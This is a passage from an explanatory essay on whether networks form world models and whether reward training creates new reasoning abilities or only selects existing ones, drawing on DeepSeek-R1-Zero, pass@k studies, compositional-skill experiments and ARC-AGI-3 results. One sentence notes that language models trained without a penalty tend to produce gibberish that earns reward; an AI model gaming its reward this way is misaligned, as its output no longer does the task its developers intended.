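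Using fewer bins improves the map but makes positions less precise, so Liu and colleagues also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When a network uses its own predictions as input for the next step, small errors accumulate, and continuous numbers are not rounded to fixed values to correct them. They therefore added noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With this change, predicting numbers worked better than predicting bins for every amount of data they tried. The network then learned what they call a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and follows it to predict the next one.

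To get a Newtonian model, they also had to restrict how far back the network could look. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × present − previous + acceleration × Δt²

If one coordinate of a planet's position goes from 10.0 to 10.9, steady motion would take it to 11.8 next. If it reaches 11.7 instead, the difference of −0.1 comes from the sun's pull. A network that is given only the latest positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to learn how the pull depends on position. Liu and colleagues report that such a network developed internal representations of the force.

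None of these changes gives the network the law of gravity, so the result counts against the view that transformers can learn only curves. But the short memory reflects physicists' knowledge that position and velocity are enough to determine what a planet will do next. The data were also simpler than in 2025, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas the earlier simulations varied it. If the sun's mass varied, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine the strength of its pull, and the network would need a longer memory.

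In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The 2026 result assumes much less, but it still depends on choosing a restriction that suits the problem. It is hard to think of an equivalent restriction for ordinary text, where an important fact may have appeared hundreds of pages earlier.

A similar problem arises with video generators, because a convincing video can break physical laws. A ball dropped from rest falls about 4.9 metres in the first second and 14.7 metres in the next. A clip in which it fell at a steady speed might look reasonable to a casual viewer, but measuring the ball's position in each frame would show the error. As with orbits, the more informative tests use speeds, masses or collisions outside the range of the training videos, where a generator can't succeed by imitating similar clips.

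### How exact a world model has to be

One could conclude from these experiments that a network that predicts accurately but incoherently has no world model. A street map is useful because someone can start anywhere on it and plan a route to anywhere else. If a network's predictions about a junction depend on the route it took there, it has no single map to plan with, only a collection of predictions that happen to agree on common routes. The shortest-path network fits this description well.

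The reply is that the tests require more accuracy than people could achieve. Someone who has visited both Rome and New York may be surprised to learn that Rome is further north. A taxi driver asked to draw Manhattan from memory would probably bend some streets and leave out others, but we would still say the driver has a mental map.

The compression test is strict. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns, the network has to be consistent on 900 turns. A network that was randomly inconsistent on one turn in 1,300 would fail about half the time. The random-walk network's 50% score is therefore compatible with a mostly correct model. When the researchers checked only the next turn, this network passed every compression test.

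This reply doesn't work for the shortest-path networks, because an inexact map should not make a single detour so damaging. It might be fairer to compare them with a blindfolded driver, though. A real driver who takes a wrong turn can see which streets lie ahead, whereas these networks get no sign that their next turn is impossible. Giving them the available streets at each junction would show how much of their failure comes from this lack of information. But the random-walk network also lacked this information, and it recovered from nearly every detour.

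## Whether reward creates new abilities or selects existing ones

Most of the networks researchers have tested for coherence learned from prediction alone. Developers first train today's strongest systems to predict human text, which produces a base model, and then train them further with reward. People who favour either prediction or reward can therefore cite the finished system's success as evidence for their view.

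For problems in mathematics and programming, a simple program can often supply the reward by checking the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives these "verifiable rewards" as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and the checker usually looks only at the answer, returning 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

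A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As Patel argued, reward training works only if some attempts succeed, which is the main reason to suspect that it only selects among abilities the model already has.

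### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual intermediate stage of training on worked examples. It gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the working between the required markers.

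The model produced about 5.3 million answers during training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers to each question, its accuracy was 86.7%, much higher than the average human competitor's.

The model's answers also became much longer. It checked its own work and tried alternative approaches more often, and at one stage of training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one solution it stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that it had reached "an aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek's researchers took this as evidence that the right incentives can lead a model to develop advanced reasoning strategies without being taught them.

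Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether the base model already reflected on its work. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions, and some of its answers included remarks such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

The growing length may also be partly a side effect of GRPO, which divides the feedback on each answer by the answer's length. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each token of the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

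They also found that a base model's score can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, and 0.0% when it also received DeepSeek's instructions. Reward training that started with those instructions could seem to teach mathematics while mostly restoring performance that the instructions had disrupted. This probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's own result, because its base model responded well to the instructions, but it may affect the many attempts to reproduce that result with Qwen2.5 models.

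### Giving the base model more attempts

If reward training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should be able to catch up by making more attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

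1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Reward training that raised its success rate from 2% to 80% would make the model far more useful but would hardly change its pass@256.

A model's average score can improve while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If, after reward training, it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three, both figures become 70%.

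Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reward-trained models did better on the first attempt in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The base models overtook them when each model was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

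Making many attempts also raises the chance of a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on problems that the base model rarely solved. They found at least one correct solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

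The pass@k test can detect new abilities when they appear. Yue and colleagues found that a base model trained to copy a stronger model's worked solutions did better than before at every k they tried. So their results are good evidence that the reward training they studied mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Reliability also matters more when a task has many stages. A model that gets each of ten stages right 2% of the time completes the task about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. At 80% per stage, it succeeds about 11% of the time. Making a model much more reliable at steps it could already perform can therefore amount to a new ability in practice.

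### Building new procedures from old steps

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reward can teach language models new skills by combining old ones, such as calculating f(g(x)) after learning to calculate f and g separately. In their experiments, a model rewarded for combining skills on one task could also combine them on a second task, where it had never been rewarded for doing so, as long as it already had that task's basic skills. They found no such transfer when they trained a model on the same data with next-token prediction.

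Their model had already trained on a huge amount of text, so it may have learned to combine skills during that training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on random chains of rewriting steps, in which a rule such as b → dff could replace b with dff or dff with b. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a single target symbol. The reward depended only on the answer's format and last symbol.

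Each answer could have at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

It did this by merging steps. Suppose the rules allow ae to become c, and bc to become a. The string bae can then become bc, and then a. The trained model learned to go straight from bae to a, although its original training data contained no such shortcuts. It kept finding new shortcuts and reusing old ones, and eventually used them more often than single rules.

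Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the base model to predict its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then stopped improving, partly because its successful answers often contained invalid steps, which it learned to repeat. GRPO instead compares successes with failures on the same question. For example, if an invalid step appears in 1 of 4 correct answers and 6 of 12 wrong ones, GRPO makes the step less likely.

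The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reward training, the model rarely solved problems that required merged steps, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly simplified "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had never required this shortcut.

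These results are the best evidence in this dispute that reward can produce something new, but the base model might have solved the harder problems one rule at a time with a higher length limit. It lacked a shorter procedure, which is a real ability but a less dramatic one than solving problems that were previously beyond it.

Even 1,024 failed attempts don't prove that a base model could never find a solution. A model with a 0.01% chance of success on each attempt would fail 1,024 times in a row about 90% of the time. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so there is no sharp line between solutions that reward training created and those the base model could already produce, but very rarely.

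### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in whether the training problems require a new combination of skills. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models rewarded separately for two mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required both, and they scored close to zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practising skills separately may not be enough, but that practising them together improves the separate skills too.

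*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that the second can't be solved without the answer to the first. After reward training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 78%, compared with 58% after ordinary reward training.

The effect of reward training also depends on what the base model has already learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems. Reward training extended a model's ability to chains of three to five parts if it had already been trained on some two-part examples, but training on the same chains produced no improvement if it had learned only the separate skills. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that the separate skills are enough, and the difference remains unexplained.

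Abdulsalam and colleagues' results suggest that the base model needs some experience of using its skills in sequence. A network whose original data rarely contained several shortening steps in a row never reliably learned the shortcuts. Giving it more shortening steps in total didn't help if they were scattered among other steps.

The length of training may matter too. The mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' main comparison had trained on fairly standard school and competition problems. The base models could already solve many of these in several attempts, so training on them required few new methods. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training does, because it let their model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts.

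Generalisation is also uneven within a single task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can make 21 as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4). Reward training taught models to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and to use forms of expression absent from their training. They still had trouble with expressions nested to the right, such as 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)). This is easier to explain if they had assembled a collection of useful parts than if they had learned one general procedure.

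Most of these results make sense if reward training can build new procedures when the problems require them and the base model already produces useful parts of them. Reward training would then do more than select complete solutions, but it would still depend on what the model had learned from prediction.

### The case for using reward from the start

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) see this dependence as the problem. They argue that predicting human text teaches a network useful but superficial correlations, which later reward training may not be able to undo. In their view, networks should first learn to reason through reward training.

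To separate reasoning from knowledge, Han and colleagues asked language models to write simple programs in two obscure languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. A Befunge program is a grid of characters, and execution can move through it in any direction. The prompts gave the full rules and some explained examples. The tasks, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items, would be easy for these models in Python.

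In Brainf\*\*k, o1 printed the word correctly 71% of the time when it had one example to follow, while none of the other five models scored above 3%. It copied text correctly 95% of the time, compared with at most 9% for the others, but sorted correctly only 1% of the time. In Befunge, several models could print words, but none could calculate factorials, and only one produced the Fibonacci sequence, in 2% of attempts.

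These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems. The scores also support Han and colleagues' proposal less than they support the usual two-stage training, because o1 was also first trained to predict text. Its advantage may come from its reward training, but o1 also differed from the other models in how much working it wrote before answering.

Han and colleagues tested this more directly with Go on a small 9-by-9 board. They trained one network only with reward. They trained a second to predict experts' moves, then trained it with reward and a penalty for departing from the moves it had learned to predict. The reward-only network won 66% of games against the second network when the penalty was small and 92% when it was larger.

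So the penalty accounts for much of the difference. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both networks could reach the same best strategy. They defend the penalty as realistic, because language models trained without one tend to produce gibberish that earns reward. But this is mainly a danger when another network judges the answers. Liu and colleagues removed the penalty when a program checked the answers, as did Yue and colleagues in their comparison of training methods. DeepSeek kept only a small penalty and regularly updated the model it compared the new model with.

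In a third experiment, Qwen 1.5B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. Reward training alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%. When it was first trained to predict the correct answers and then trained with reward, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test. The model had learned to answer immediately, so it never produced the intermediate steps that reward could have strengthened. This is good evidence against training on answers alone, but much of the text that language models learn from includes explanations.

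Nobody in these experiments trained a language model from scratch by reward. A network choosing at random from a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²³ attempts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest starting with artificial puzzles that use few symbols and moving gradually towards language. They would also store knowledge in a separate memory and let the reasoning network read only a little at a time, so that it is less likely to rely on accidental correlations. A short memory did help the network that predicted planetary orbits learn about forces. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that skills learned from the puzzles may not transfer to language, and that knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate.

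### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Problems in mathematics and programming resemble much of what people have written, so a model that solves them may be drawing on familiar methods. It is harder to rely on familiar methods in the ARC-AGI-3 games that Marcus cited, because a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

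The score also depends on how efficiently the model plays. For each level that it completes, it gets

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as that player scores 25%. A model could therefore complete every level and still score well below 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised paper. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's system for managing the model's context.

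The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the standard one, Astra has to select what to keep in its written notes. The second also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so much of its shortfall in the standard test probably came from losing information about its earlier work. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect. It scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The fair figure to compare with the launch score is therefore 62.7%.

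Astra's play is good evidence that a trained system can infer the rules of an unfamiliar environment and plan with them. With OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In another test that let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for fighting and for moving guards, and wrote code to compare its predictions with what happened. Such a program contains an explicit model of how each action changes the state of that game. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

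The games don't show where this ability came from. Astra's parameters presumably stay the same while it plays, so its skill at working out rules probably comes from earlier training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their contributions.

Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, although this doesn't show that the company trained it on such games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

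A better test would compare a base model with no reward training, a version of it rewarded only for mathematics and programming, and a version rewarded for playing games. Each would play new games many times, with the same memory and limit on actions. If the base model sometimes won, reward might mainly have made its existing ability more reliable. If only the version trained on games won, that would suggest the skill depended on practising similar games. If the version trained on mathematics and programming also won regularly, and the base model almost never did, that would be much better evidence that reward can produce general abilities beyond the tasks it covers.
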